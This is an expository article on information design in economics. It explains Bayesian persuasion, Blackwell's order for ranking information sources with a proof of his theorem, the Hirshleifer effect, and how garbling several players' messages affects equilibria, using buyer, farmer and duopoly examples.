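# Blackwell Informativeness and Information Design in Mechanisms: When Less Disclosure Preserves an Equilibrium

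## States, messages and mechanisms

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory in which a designer writes the rules of an interaction, such as an auction or a vote, for participants who have private knowledge and pursue their own interests. In information design, a younger branch, the rules stay fixed and the designer chooses what the participants learn before they act. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) defines it the same way. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, Kamenica (2019) gives the examples of a school that helps its students find jobs by issuing only coarse grades and of noisy traffic information that reduces congestion. He points out that such methods can work even when everyone is fully rational and understands where the information comes from.

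Most institutions involve choosing both the rules and what to disclose. A seller who runs an auction, for example, sets the bidding rules and decides how much to publish about the item on sale. It therefore matters whether rules that work when participants know a great deal still work when they know less. A natural tool for this question is the ranking of information sources that David Blackwell published in the early 1950s, in which one source is better than another if the second is in effect a garbled copy of the first. The ranking is about a single person making a decision, so applying it takes much more care when several people each have to guess what the others know and will do.

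### The state and the messages about it

The *state*, written ω, is the fact that affects people's payoffs and that at least some of them do not know. Everyone initially assigns the same probability p(ω), the *prior*, to each state ω.

A buyer is considering a good of uncertain quality. The good is worth 2 to the buyer if the state is Low and 8 if it is High, and p(Low) = p(High) = 1/2. A seller posts a fixed price, which the buyer can accept or reject. Rejecting it gives the buyer 0. Without further information, the good's expected value to the buyer is 2 × 1/2 + 8 × 1/2 = 5.

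A *disclosure policy* is a rule for sending messages about the state that the designer fixes in advance. It gives the probability π(m|ω) of sending message m when the state is ω. With several participants, m is a list (m_1, …, m_n), and participant i sees only m_i. The policy is *public* if everybody always sees the same message and *private* otherwise. Private messages can be correlated, as in the model of *Optimal Disclosure of Information to a Privately Informed Receiver* (2021). For example, a seller could ensure that two bidders never both get good news.

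Participants may also know things that do not come from the designer, such as how much they like a painting's style. Participant i's private knowledge is the *type* t_i. Notation varies: *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) uses θ for the state, while *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (Doval and Smolin, 2025) uses θ for the type. Some authors call a disclosure policy a "signal", while others call it an "experiment" or "information structure".

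Now suppose the seller has an inspector look at the good and publish a one-word report, "good" or "poor", which is right three times in four whichever the state. So π(good|High) = 3/4 and π(good|Low) = 1/4. A buyer who reads "good" updates by Bayes' rule:

p(High|good) = π(good|High) p(High) / [π(good|High) p(High) + π(good|Low) p(Low)] = (3/4 × 1/2) / (3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2) = 3/4.

This is the buyer's *posterior belief*, and it makes the good worth 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 2 = 6.5 to them. After "poor", the posterior probability of High is 1/4 and the good is worth 3.5.

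The two reports are equally likely, and the average of 6.5 and 3.5 is 5, the buyer's initial estimate. Posterior beliefs must average to the prior, a property that Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) call Bayes plausibility in *Bayesian Persuasion*. They also prove that for any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some policy produces it. The seller therefore cannot raise the buyer's estimate on average, but spreading it out may still help because buying is a yes-or-no decision. At a price of 6, the buyer never buys without an inspector and buys half the time with one.

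### Commitment

All this assumes that the buyer can trust the report. The usual assumption is that the designer *commits* to the policy. The designer chooses π before the state is realized, everybody knows π, and the message then follows π even if the designer would prefer to send a different one. Bergemann and Morris stress this order because it separates information design from models in which an informed party observes the state first and then decides what to say. The designer never needs to know the state. For example, a doctor who orders a test with known error rates has chosen a disclosure policy without knowing what is wrong with the patient.

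Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that this assumption is strong, but list settings where it is nearly true. US prosecutors have a legal duty to hand over material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals consider a randomized trial only if the researchers registered its design before enrolling anyone. A soft drink maker that runs a public taste test can hardly hide the result.

The seller with the compliant inspector is a harder case because nothing obvious stops the seller from ordering five inspections and publishing only the best result. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) addresses this problem by splitting commitment into three assumptions: the receiver knows what information the sender set out to gather, the sender passes all of it on, and the sender cannot forge or misreport a result. The paper then drops the first two assumptions.

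One of their examples is close to the buyer's problem. A product is Low or High with equal probability, and a customer will adopt it only if the probability of High is at least 3/4. A seller with full commitment would run one test that a High product always passes and a Low product passes with probability 1/3, so that a pass raises the customer's probability of High to exactly 3/4. Suppose instead that the seller tests in private, has an even chance of being able to run another test after each one, and shows the customer a pass whenever there is one. The customer anticipates this and discounts the pass. In equilibrium the seller then uses a stricter test, which a Low product passes with probability only 1/5. With repeated attempts, a Low product still gets a pass with probability 1/3, so the customer's posterior is again 3/4 and the seller does as well as with full commitment.

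Arieli and Stewart prove this for a wide class of problems, provided that the sender can always run at least one test and the receiver has some response bad enough to deter odd disclosures. Public and complete disclosure therefore matters less than it might seem. They keep the third part, the ban on forgery, and in most models where messages are unverifiable talk, the sender does worse. Their result covers only one sender and one receiver, so full commitment remains an assumption in the several-person problems below.

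### Mechanisms and equilibria

A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns what participants do or report into an outcome and payments. The idea goes back to Leonid Hurwicz. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics Nobel, compares a mechanism to a machine that compiles and processes the messages it receives. This section calls the participants' messages to the mechanism *reports*, to distinguish them from the designer's messages m. A posted price is about the simplest mechanism, with two possible reports, yes and no.

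A *strategy* σ_i(t_i, m_i) gives what participant i does with type t_i after message m_i. The strategies form an *equilibrium*, or more exactly a Bayes Nash equilibrium, if nobody gains by changing only their own. Writing u_i for participant i's payoff, the condition is that for every type, every message and every alternative action a_i,

E[u_i | t_i, m_i, i plays σ_i(t_i, m_i)] ≥ E[u_i | t_i, m_i, i plays a_i].

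The expectation is over everything participant i does not know, namely the state and the others' types and messages, with the others playing their own strategies. For the lone buyer it is much simpler: if q is the posterior probability of High, the good's expected value is 2 + 6q, and the buyer buys when that is at least the price.

Many mechanisms ask people for their private information. Such a mechanism is *incentive compatible* if telling the truth is an equilibrium. Hurwicz's original 1972 version was stricter. It required truth to be each person's best report whatever the others reported. The Bayesian version requires this only on average, which is easier to satisfy. The Academy's example is Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet's 1979 scheme for financing public goods such as bridges. It gets people to reveal what the bridge is worth to them and balances the budget. The older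 schemes with the stricter property generally could not do both.

The weaker requirement, however, depends on what participants know. "On average" means averaging over what a participant does not know, so a change in their information changes the average, and truth-telling may stop being worthwhile even if the rules stay the same.

The same goes for the *participation constraint*, which requires that joining be at least as good as staying out given what the participant knows: E[u_i | t_i, m_i] ≥ 0 if staying out is worth 0. The d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet scheme violates this constraint because some people would rather stay out once they know their own type, so it works only where participation is compulsory. In the buyer example, at a price of 4, a buyer who knows nothing joins because the expected value is 5, but a buyer who has read "poor" stays out because the expected value is 3.5.

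### Information to act on, information to pay on

In the posted-price example, the quality of the good affects only what the buyer wants to do. The rules of a mechanism can also depend on quality directly. Suppose the seller charges 1 if the state is Low and 9 if it is High, and sends the bill after delivery. A buyer who does not know the state expects to pay 5 for a good worth 5 on average, so she is indifferent and willing to accept. A buyer who knows that the state is High refuses to pay 9 for a good worth 8.

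What the buyer knows when deciding is separate from what the payment can depend on. A contract can refer to the state only if somebody can establish it afterwards, and economists call such a state *contractible*. Payments can also affect what the buyer knows: if the seller uses the same tariff every day while the state stays fixed, the buyer can infer the state from the first bill. Doval and Smolin develop a theory of the constraint that this kind of leak places on the designer.

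*Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (Xia, 2025) shows that the same ranking of information does not work both for making decisions and for paying experts. In its leading example, a firm hires a consultant to predict whether a product will be profitable in the long run. The consultant must be paid before anybody can know, so the firm ties the fee to something noisy, such as early sales. Xia compares two noisy indicators, each with two possible readings. The first points to the true state with probability 0.7 in either state. The second gives its first reading with probability 0.5 in one state and 0.2 in the other. With even prior odds, the first reading of the second indicator is slightly stronger evidence than either reading of the first indicator (a posterior of about 0.71 against 0.70), and its other reading is a good deal weaker (about 0.62). Which indicator is better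 for somebody who has to act on the information therefore depends on the decision. For paying the consultant, the first is always cheaper, whatever the firm wants investigated and whatever the investigation costs, because what matters is how far the fee can separate a right report from a wrong one.

Blackwell's ranking, then, is about information to act on, and one should not lean on it to rank the things a contract might mention.

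### What "preserved" means

Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, split a game with uncertainty into a *basic game* (the actions, payoffs and prior) and an *information structure* (the signals players receive). A new disclosure policy changes only the information structure. We can therefore ask whether an equilibrium survives the change, but "survive" could mean at least three things.

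Preserving an equilibrium could mean that people follow the same strategy. At a price of 4, a buyer does best to buy after "good" and refuse after "poor", whether the inspector is right three times in four or always. Yet under this same strategy, a High good sells three times in four with the first inspector and every time with the second.

It could also mean the same outcome in each state, with each combination of actions equally likely given ω under both information structures. This is the usual sense in the literature on comparing information. *Garbling of signals and outcome equivalence* treats two information structures as equivalent if they induce the same equilibrium outcomes. Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang (2025), in *Comparison of Oracles*, rank sources of public information by whether one can match the equilibrium outcomes of another in every game. Both comparisons concern whole sets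 of equilibria, whereas a designer with a working mechanism usually cares about one equilibrium.

The loosest reading, that everyone's expected payoff stays the same, is too permissive. At a price of exactly 5, an uninformed buyer has an expected payoff of 0 from either buying or refusing, but if the buyer refuses, the seller goes from a certain sale to none.

From here on, an equilibrium is *preserved* if the same behaviour is still an equilibrium under the new policy and produces the same outcome in each state. Payoffs are then also the same. Participants must still be able to behave as before. For example, a buyer who bought only after a "good" report cannot keep doing so once the seller stops publishing reports.

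An equilibrium that holds when people know less can fail when they learn more, as it does for the buyer facing a bill of 1 or 9. Does an equilibrium that holds when people know more also hold when they know less? It is tempting to say yes, because people who would not change course with more knowledge seem to have no reason to do so with less.

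## The Blackwell order: when one source of information is better than another

For a person deciding alone, "knowing less" has an exact meaning. Take the buyer again, but with a better inspector, who is right with probability 0.8 whichever the state. The buyer never sees the inspector's own word. A careless clerk copies it out and, with probability 1/3, writes the opposite. The copy is right if the inspector was right and the clerk copied faithfully, or if the inspector was wrong and the clerk slipped:

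0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6.

The clerk has never looked at the good, so the slips have nothing to do with its quality. This makes the copy a *garbling* of the original. In general, a policy π′ is a garbling of π if there is a rule γ(m′|m), the probability of writing m′ when the original message was m, such that

π′(m′|ω) = Σ_m γ(m′|m) π(m|ω) for every message m′ and every state ω.

γ does not depend on the state. If the clerk made errors more often with Low goods than with High ones, the copy could contain information that the original lacked. One policy is *more informative* than another in the *Blackwell order* if the other is a garbling of it.

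The loss from the clerk's slips depends on what the buyer is trying to do. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, measures the value of a source by how much it raises the best expected payoff a person can get. If a person only has to guess the state, with a payoff of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and starts from an even prior, a report that is right with probability q is worth q − 1/2. The inspector's word is then worth 0.3 and the clerk's copy 0.1. For the buyer facing a price of 6, a "good" report from the inspector raises the item's expected value to 2 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.8, so buying gains 0.8. That report comes half the time, so the inspector's word is worth 0.4 on average. A "good" report from the clerk raises the expected value only to 5.6, so the buyer never buys and the copy is worth nothing.

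### The theorem

Blackwell's theorem connects garbling to usefulness. For two disclosure policies π and π′, with finitely many states, these four statements are equivalent:

1. π′ is a garbling of π.
2. Whatever the available actions, any strategy based on π′ has a counterpart based on π that leads to each action with the same probability in each state.
3. In every decision problem, and from every prior, a person who maximises expected utility does at least as well with π as with π′.
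4. The posterior beliefs under π are a *mean-preserving spread* of those under π′. That is, replacing each posterior under π′ with a random one that averages back to it can produce the distribution of posteriors under π.

The word "every" in the third statement matters because two sources can be equally useful in one decision problem even when one is more informative. Liang's example compares one reading of a report that is right three times in four with two independent readings. The second reading doesn't help someone guess the state from an even prior. If it agrees with the first, the guess stays the same, and if it disagrees, the odds return to even, so the original guess is as good as the other. But at a price of 6, the buyer gains 0.25 on average from one reading and about 0.44 from two, since two "good" readings raise the probability of High to 0.9. The second reading spreads out the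 probability of High without changing its average. After one "good" reading the probability is 0.75, and the second moves it to 0.9 with probability 5/8 or to 0.5 with probability 3/8, which averages to 0.75.

The theorem took a few years to complete. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell wrote for statisticians, using "experiments" for disclosure policies and losses for payoffs. The idea of comparing experiments by the results a person can attain came from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Blackwell proved that garbling an experiment never makes it more useful, but he proved the converse only for two states and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein then settled it for experiments with finitely many outcomes. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), Blackwell gave a new proof that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

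### Why the four statements are equivalent

Most of the proof is short. Start with a garbling rule γ and any strategy σ(a|m′) for someone who sees the garbled message. Someone who sees the original can apply γ herself, with dice, and then play σ on the result. In state ω she takes action a with probability

Σ_m π(m|ω) Σ_m′ γ(m′|m) σ(a|m′) = Σ_m′ π′(m′|ω) σ(a|m′),

which is exactly the probability under π′. So anything attainable with the garbled messages is attainable with the originals.

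To prove the converse, let the actions be the messages of π′, and consider the strategy of naming the message received. If someone who sees π can match that strategy's distribution of actions in every state, then her own strategy is a rule for drawing m′ from m without looking at the state. This rule is the γ in the definition of garbling.

If d(a|ω) is the probability of action a in state ω, the person's expected payoff is Σ_ω p(ω) Σ_a d(a|ω) u(a, ω). The strategy affects this payoff only through d. Every d attainable under π′ is also attainable under π, so the best payoff under π is at least as high as under π′.

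The route through posteriors, which Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, sets out in full, gives another way to see this. Let q_m be the posterior belief after the original message m. Once a person knows m, the garbled message m′ adds nothing about the state. The belief of someone who sees only m′ is therefore an average of the beliefs she might have had:

q′_m′ = Σ_m Pr(m|m′) q_m.

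If the clerk wrote "good", the probability that the inspector also wrote "good" is 2/3. The probability of High is then 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Each belief under π′ therefore spreads out into beliefs under π whose mean is the original belief.

Let v(q) be the best expected payoff of a person whose belief is q. Each action's expected payoff is linear in q, and v(q) is the largest of these payoffs, so v is convex. By Jensen's inequality, v(q′_m′) ≤ Σ_m Pr(m|m′) v(q_m) for every m′. Averaging over m′ shows that the expected payoff is at least as high under π as under π′ in every decision problem.

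The hard direction is to show that if π is at least as good as π′ in every decision problem, then π′ is a garbling of π. The usual proof starts with a π′ that is not a garbling of π and constructs a decision problem in which π′ does better. Any policy that uses the messages of π′ is a table of numbers, one for each pair of a message and a state, so we can treat it as a point in space. The policies that are garblings of π form a closed set, which is convex because a random mixture of two garbling rules is another garbling rule. Since π′ lies outside this set, a hyperplane separates them, so there are weights w(m′, ω) for which Σ w(m′, ω) π′(m′|ω) is strictly larger than the same sum for any garbling of π.

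We use these weights to define the decision problem. Let the actions again be the messages of π′, and let action m′ have payoff w(m′, ω)/p(ω) in state ω. Someone who sees π′ and takes the action matching its message has an expected payoff equal to the larger sum. Someone who sees π must base her action on m, which amounts to garbling π, so her expected payoff is strictly lower. This contradicts the assumption that π is at least as good as π′ in every problem.

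Börgers reaches the same result with a zero-sum game in which one player picks the losses and the other picks a garbling of π. The equilibrium garbling does at least as well as π′ for every choice of losses, which is possible only if it reproduces π′ exactly.

Dividing by p(ω) also shows why the prior hardly matters. Making a state half as likely has the same effect on choices as halving the payoffs in that state, so it is enough to compare two sources under a single prior that gives every state some probability.

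### Sources that the order does not rank

Many pairs of sources have no ranking at all. Suppose that, instead of an inspector, a certifier looks for proof that the good is High. If the good is High, she finds proof half the time and issues a certificate. Otherwise she publishes nothing, and a Low good never gets a certificate. From an even prior, a certificate makes High certain, and its absence lowers the probability of High to

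(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/3.

An inspector who is right with probability 0.7 gives posteriors of 0.7 and 0.3. The certifier is better for guessing the state. A person who guesses High after a certificate and Low otherwise is right with probability 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.75, compared with 0.7 using the inspector.

A price of 4 reverses the ranking. Without a certificate the good is worth exactly 4, so the buyer may as well always buy, and the certifier's work has changed nothing. The inspector's "poor" lowers the good's value to 3.8, and the buyer avoids a small loss by refusing. The buyer's average gain at three prices is:

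| What the buyer sees | Price 4 | Price 5 | Price 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Report right with probability 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Report right with probability 0.7 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Report right with probability 0.8 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Certificate or nothing | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The buyer prefers the 0.7 inspector at prices between 3.8 and 4.4, is indifferent between the inspector and the certifier at 4.4, and prefers the certifier at higher prices.

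By the theorem, neither source can be a garbling of the other, and we can check this directly. The inspector sometimes uses each word for a Low good, so any rule that issues certificates based only on the word would sometimes certify a Low good, which the certifier never does. Someone imitating the inspector from the certifier's results must write "good" for 30% of Low goods, and since none of these have certificates, she must write it for 30% of all goods without certificates. Even if she also writes "good" for every certified good, High goods get it only 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.3 = 65% of the time, compared with 70% from the inspector.

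For sources with two possible messages and two states, Blackwell showed in 1951 that one source is more informative than another if the other's two posteriors lie within the range of its own two. The certifier's posteriors are 1/3 and 1, and the range between them does not contain both 0.3 and 0.7. The range from 0.3 to 0.7 does not contain both 1/3 and 1 either, so neither source is more informative than the other. The certifier is more informative than any inspector who is right at most two times in three, because that inspector's posteriors do lie between 1/3 and 1. Someone who sees only the certifier's results can imitate an inspector who is right exactly two times in three by writing "good" on every certified item and on a random third of the rest.

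With two states and more than two messages, one source is more informative than another exactly when, for every threshold t between 0 and 1, the average amount by which its posterior falls short of t (counting zero when it does not) is at least as large. In the buyer's problem, this is the same as comparing average gains at every price from 2 to 8. A buyer who does at least as well with one source at all those prices would therefore do at least as well with it in any decision problem about this good.

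Sources are harder to rank when there are three states, because a source can be informative about one question and useless for another. In an example that follows Blackwell's, a good is Poor, Fair or Fine with equal probability. It passes a first test with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, and a second test with probability 0.4, 0.5 or 0.7. The first test leaves the probability of Fair at 1/3 whatever the result, while the second lowers it to about 0.31 after a pass and raises it to about 0.36 after a fail. Only the second test therefore helps someone offered a bet on Fair at two to one, even though it looks weaker in every way.

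Blackwell concluded that the order is quite strong when there are more than two states, since arbitrarily small changes in the probabilities can destroy a ranking. Bracketing still has a counterpart in that case. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) covers sources with as many messages as there are states. It plots each message as a point whose coordinates are the message's likelihoods in each other state relative to its likelihood in a reference state. If the points of one source are the corners of a proper simplex (a triangle for three states), that source is more informative than another exactly when all of the other's points lie inside the simplex.

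Another response is to use a less demanding order. In 1953 Blackwell considered comparisons restricted to decision problems with a fixed number of actions. Chen (2025), in *Ranking Statistical Experiments via the Linear Convex Order and the Lorenz Zonoid*, develops a *linear-Blackwell order*, which compares the spread of posteriors only along straight lines through the space of beliefs, and applies it to problems with two actions. Such an order can rank more pairs, but not when there are only two states, because a belief is then a single number and the restricted comparison is equivalent to the full one. Orders of this kind therefore cannot rank the certifier against the 0.7 inspector.

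### What else the person knows

The theorem compares sources as if each were the person's only one. Most real decisions draw on several, and whether this matters depends on how the sources are related. Whether one source is a garbling of another depends only on the probabilities of their messages in each state, so nobody needs to have made the weaker message from the stronger one. A second inspector who works alone and is right with probability 0.6 counts as a garbling of the first, just as the clerk's copy does, although she has never seen the first report. Liang makes the same point with two noisy measurements of a quantity, whose errors may or may not be related.

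A buyer who already has the first report learns nothing more from the clerk's copy, but does learn more from the second inspector's report. At a price of 6.5, the buyer gains 0.15 on average with the first report alone. With both inspectors' reports, the buyer gains 0.18 on average by buying only when both are "good".

Adding the same third source to each of two ranked sources preserves their ranking if the third is independent of both given the state, as Blackwell proved in 1951. The ranking can fail if the third source is correlated with one of them. Suppose a friend knows the good's true quality but will tell the buyer only whether the clerk's copy is right. The copy is wrong 40% of the time in either state, so the friend's remark alone gives no information about quality. Combined with the copy, it reveals the state. Combined with the inspector's original word, it only changes the probability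 that the original is right, to 8/9 if the copy is right and 2/3 if the copy is wrong. At a price of 5, the buyer gains 1.5 on average with the copy and the friend's remark but only 0.9 with the original and the remark, so this buyer should prefer the garbled copy.

Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, characterise the ranking that holds whatever the person wants and whatever other information she has. This ranking is much more demanding than Blackwell's. One source ranks above another exactly when each of its messages either reveals the state or settles which message the other source would have given, a condition called *reveal-or-refine*. A score out of ten ranks above a pass or fail mark computed from the score. The inspector's word does not rank above the clerk's copy, because someone who has read the original still doesn't know whether the clerk made a copying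 mistake. The condition is sufficient because a person who can work out the other message can do anything she would have done with it, whatever else she learns, and a person who knows the state doesn't need the other message.

The "other information" that breaks a Blackwell ranking can be a second report that arrives later. Whitmeyer and Williams (2024), in *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*, adapt an example by Greenshtein in which a person must choose Left or Right. The true state is Right with probability 4/5. Two independent reports are correct with probabilities 3/4 and 2/3. The person reads one of them, then either acts at once or reads the other first at a small cost. Given the payoffs, she should choose Right only if both reports indicate Right.

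If the first report points Left, she acts immediately, because the other report can no longer change her choice. If it points Right, it is worth waiting for the other report. She makes the same choices in either order, so the order only affects how often she waits. She waits 65% of the time if she reads the more informative report first and 60% if she reads the less informative one first, so she is better off starting with the less informative one. Whitmeyer and Williams prove that reversals like this cannot occur if the report that comes first is better in the reveal-or-refine sense.

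### What the theorem assumes

The proof uses expected utility when it averages payoffs across messages, so people with other preferences, such as an aversion to unknown odds, may not rank sources this way. The proof also allows the person to randomise. Börgers explains that if she couldn't, pure noise could look useful because it would give her a way to mix actions.

The most important assumption is that a person can ignore information. Someone who sees more can always discard or garble the extra information and act as before, so it never lowers her payoff. This would not hold if she had to pay to read a report, or if a seller could see that she had read it and change the price.

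For one person, this assumption also implies that behaviour that is optimal under π stays optimal under the garbled, less informative policy π′, as long as she can still produce the same outcome in each state. Her payoff is then the same under both policies. No other strategy under π′ can do better, because she could also attain its payoff under π, where the original behaviour was already the best. For example, at a price of 4, a buyer who reads the clerk's copy buys regardless of what it says, and buying is still optimal if she stops receiving the copy.

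The argument assumes that everything else stays fixed, including what other people learn, so Lagziel and colleagues, among others, have had to construct separate orders for settings with several participants.

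## Why more information can hurt when several people act

Someone who decides alone can always ignore what she learns. When two people's outcomes depend on each other's choices, each also has to consider how the other will use the information, and both can end up worse off for having it.

Suppose one farmer owns a hill farm and another owns a valley farm. In a wet year, the hill farm yields 100 and the valley farm floods and yields nothing. In a dry year, the valley farm yields 100 and the hill farm yields nothing. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and each farmer's utility is the square root of what she ends up with, so both dislike risk. On her own, each farmer has an expected utility of 1/2 × √100 + 1/2 × √0 = 5. If they agree in advance to split the harvest equally, each gets 50 every year, for a utility of √50, or about 7.07.

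Suppose a perfectly accurate forecaster publishes the coming year's weather before the farmers have signed anything. If the year will be wet, the hill farmer has no reason to give up half of her harvest, because the valley farmer has nothing to offer in return. If it will be dry, the valley farmer refuses for the same reason. They make no agreement, and each farmer's expected utility before the forecast falls back to 5. A sure 25 gives the same utility, so each farmer would give up as much as 25 of her assured 50 to prevent the forecast.

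Economists call this loss the *Hirshleifer effect*, after Hirshleifer (1971), who argued in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* that risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to stay silent until they had finished trading. In his main numerical example, public news leaves people no worse off. Every trader owns 100 units of corn now and will own either 200 (with probability 0.6) or 80 next year. With logarithmic utility, each has an expected utility of 9.54. A trader who secretly learns next year's harvest can sell her claims to corn in the state that will not happen while others still pay for them, which raises her expected utility to 10.21. It rises to 10.88 if she bets everything and then tells everyone. But if everyone learns the news at once, prices adjust, nobody trades, and utility stays at 9.54, so Hirshleifer concludes that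 the community as a whole should pay nothing for such public news.

A forecast does no harm to farmers who have already signed their agreement, and Hirshleifer thought this the more realistic timing. Information also has social value when people can change what they produce. Farmers who know that a wet year is coming can plant more on the hill, so the forecast's net value depends on whether that gain exceeds the loss of insurance. *The Two Faces of Information*, a later working paper, combines both effects in one model. Public information helps people protect themselves against shocks, but it also weakens the market for insurance. When that market is the better protection, even free and precise public information is undesirable.

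A less accurate forecast does less harm. Suppose that after reading it the farmers can still trade promises to deliver grain in a wet year for promises to deliver grain in a dry year, each priced at the probability of that kind of year. If everyone now thinks a wet year has probability r, the hill farmer's harvest is worth 100r and the valley farmer's is worth 100(1 − r). Both insure fully, so each ends up with that amount of grain whatever the weather.

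| Forecast published before trading | Amounts the farmers end up with | Average utility | Sure amount with the same utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 and 50 | 7.07 | 50 |
| Right with probability 0.6 | 60 and 40 | 7.04 | 49.5 |
| Right with probability 0.8 | 80 and 20 | 6.71 | 45 |
| Always right | 100 and 0 | 5.00 | 25 |

A lone decision maker's best payoff is convex in her belief, so more information never lowers its expected value. Here the hill farmer's utility is 10√r and the valley farmer's is 10√(1 − r), and both are concave in the belief r. By Jensen's inequality, a public forecast that is more informative in Blackwell's sense either lowers each farmer's expected utility or leaves it unchanged.

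### What the others know that you know

Suppose instead that only the hill farmer hears the forecast, and the valley farmer suspects nothing. She refuses to sign if the year will be wet and signs if it will be dry, so her expected utility is 1/2 × √100 + 1/2 × √50, or about 8.54, compared with 7.07 when they share in ignorance. If the valley farmer knows that she has heard the forecast, he can infer from her willingness to sign that the year will be dry and that he would be giving away half of a good harvest. He refuses, and each farmer's expected utility returns to 5. The hill farmer has the same information in both cases, so her loss comes from his knowing that she has it.

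Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, gives a general explanation of why a better-informed player can do worse. Such a loss appears when we compare two different games, one in which the other players know she is uninformed and one in which they know she is informed and act accordingly. Neyman argues that both situations should instead be compared within one larger game, and proves that a player cannot then be worse off in equilibrium if her information improves and no one else's does.

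In a standard example with two competing firms, one firm earns less when it can see the other's output before choosing its own. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) describes the example without numbers, so suppose that the price is 12 minus total output and that production costs nothing. If the firms choose their outputs at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm, the follower, sees the other's output before choosing, the leader produces 6, because he knows that the follower's best reply is then only 3. The leader earns 18, and the follower's profit falls from 16 to 9.

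Both cases can be part of a larger game in which the leader thinks it equally likely that the follower can see his output and that she cannot. In equilibrium he produces 4.8. The follower produces 3.6 and earns 12.96 whether or not she can see his output, because a follower who cannot see it still predicts it correctly. Being able to see does not lower her profit here, but her profit falls from 16 to 12.96 to 9 as the probability the leader assigns to her seeing his output rises from 0 to 1/2 to 1.

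Neyman's theorem explains the loss but does not help a designer avoid it. Everyone knows the disclosure policy before it takes effect, so changing the policy changes the game. The designer therefore has to compare different games, which is the comparison Neyman objects to.

Bertschinger and colleagues point out that a game often has several equilibria, and a change in information can alter all of them, or even their number, so it is unclear which equilibrium before the change to compare with which one after it. They avoid this problem by following a single equilibrium through a very small change. They prove that even then, in almost any game, some small change gives a player more information and a lower payoff, unless one restricts in advance which changes to allow. Any useful theorem therefore has to be limited to certain games or to carefully chosen comparisons.

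### Three ways to garble several messages

A lone decision maker needs to know only how likely each of her messages is in each state. In a game, a player can also use her message to infer what messages others received, and this can matter more than how accurate her message is about the state.

*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) gives an example. One of four equally likely states has occurred, and two players each name one. If Player 1 names the true state, she wins 5 from Player 2 if he has named it too and 12 if he has not. If she is wrong, nobody pays. Player 2 therefore tries to match Player 1's guess. Suppose both see the same reading, which is right with probability 0.9. Each names the state it shows, and Player 1 wins 4.5 on average. Now suppose they see separate readings with independent errors. Player 2's is still right with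 probability 0.9, but Player 1's is right with probability only 0.85. Player 1's reading is now less informative in Blackwell's sense, yet she wins about 4.85 on average because Player 2 matches her guess less often.

The result changes if we add noise to Player 1's copy of the shared reading until that copy is right with probability 0.85. She then wins only about 4.26, because Player 2 still has a good idea of what she saw. Player 1's information, taken alone, is the same here as with the separate reading. We therefore have to look at everyone's messages together to say that one information structure is a garbled version of another, and there is more than one way to garble them.

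A garbling is still a rule γ(m′|m) that does not depend on the state, but m = (m_1, …, m_n) now lists everyone's old messages and m′ lists the new ones.

In an *unrestricted joint garbling*, γ can be any such rule, so each person's new message may depend on everybody's old messages. Someone who reads all the old messages and then sends each person a new one could carry it out.

In an *individual garbling*, also called an independent garbling, each person has her own clerk, who reads only her message and makes his own slips:

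γ(m′|m) = γ_1(m′_1|m_1) × … × γ_n(m′_n|m_n).

In a *coordinated garbling*, the clerks still read only their own person's message, but they can all see the same coin or die and choose their rules by it. If λ_k is the probability that the draw comes up k,

γ(m′|m) = Σ_k λ_k γ_1^k(m′_1|m_1) × … × γ_n^k(m′_n|m_n).

The draw is independent of the state and of everyone's messages. An individual garbling is a coordinated garbling whose draw has only one possible result.

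Even when clerks have no messages to read, they can do more by coordinating. If they share a coin, they can send everyone "heads" or everyone "tails", while clerks working separately can only send unrelated words.

The secretary can do far more. Suppose that two partners are considering a good whose quality is equally likely to be High or Low. An inspector who knows the quality tosses a fair coin and tells one partner how it landed. He tells the other partner the same thing if the good is High and the opposite if it is Low. Each partner hears "heads" or "tails" with equal probability whatever the quality, so neither learns anything about the good from their own report. Both partners earn 1 if both name the quality correctly and 0 otherwise. The best they can do in equilibrium is agree on a guess beforehand, which is right half the time and gives a payoff of 1/2. A secretary who reads both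 reports can work out the quality and send it to both partners. The secretary never looks at the good, so this is a garbling by the definition, yet it raises the partners' payoff from 1/2 to 1.

An unrestricted joint garbling can pass information from one person to another, so it does not always leave each person with less information. Coordinated and individual garblings cannot pass information this way, and the choice between them depends on what one wants to compare.

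### When everyone wants the same thing

The partners are in a *common-interest game*, in which everyone receives the same payoff in every outcome. In 2010, Ehud Lehrer, Dinah Rosenberg and Eran Shmaya found an exact counterpart of Blackwell's theorem for these games. With finitely many states and messages, the best equilibrium payoff under π is at least as high as under π′ in every common-interest game if and only if π′ is a coordinated garbling of π.

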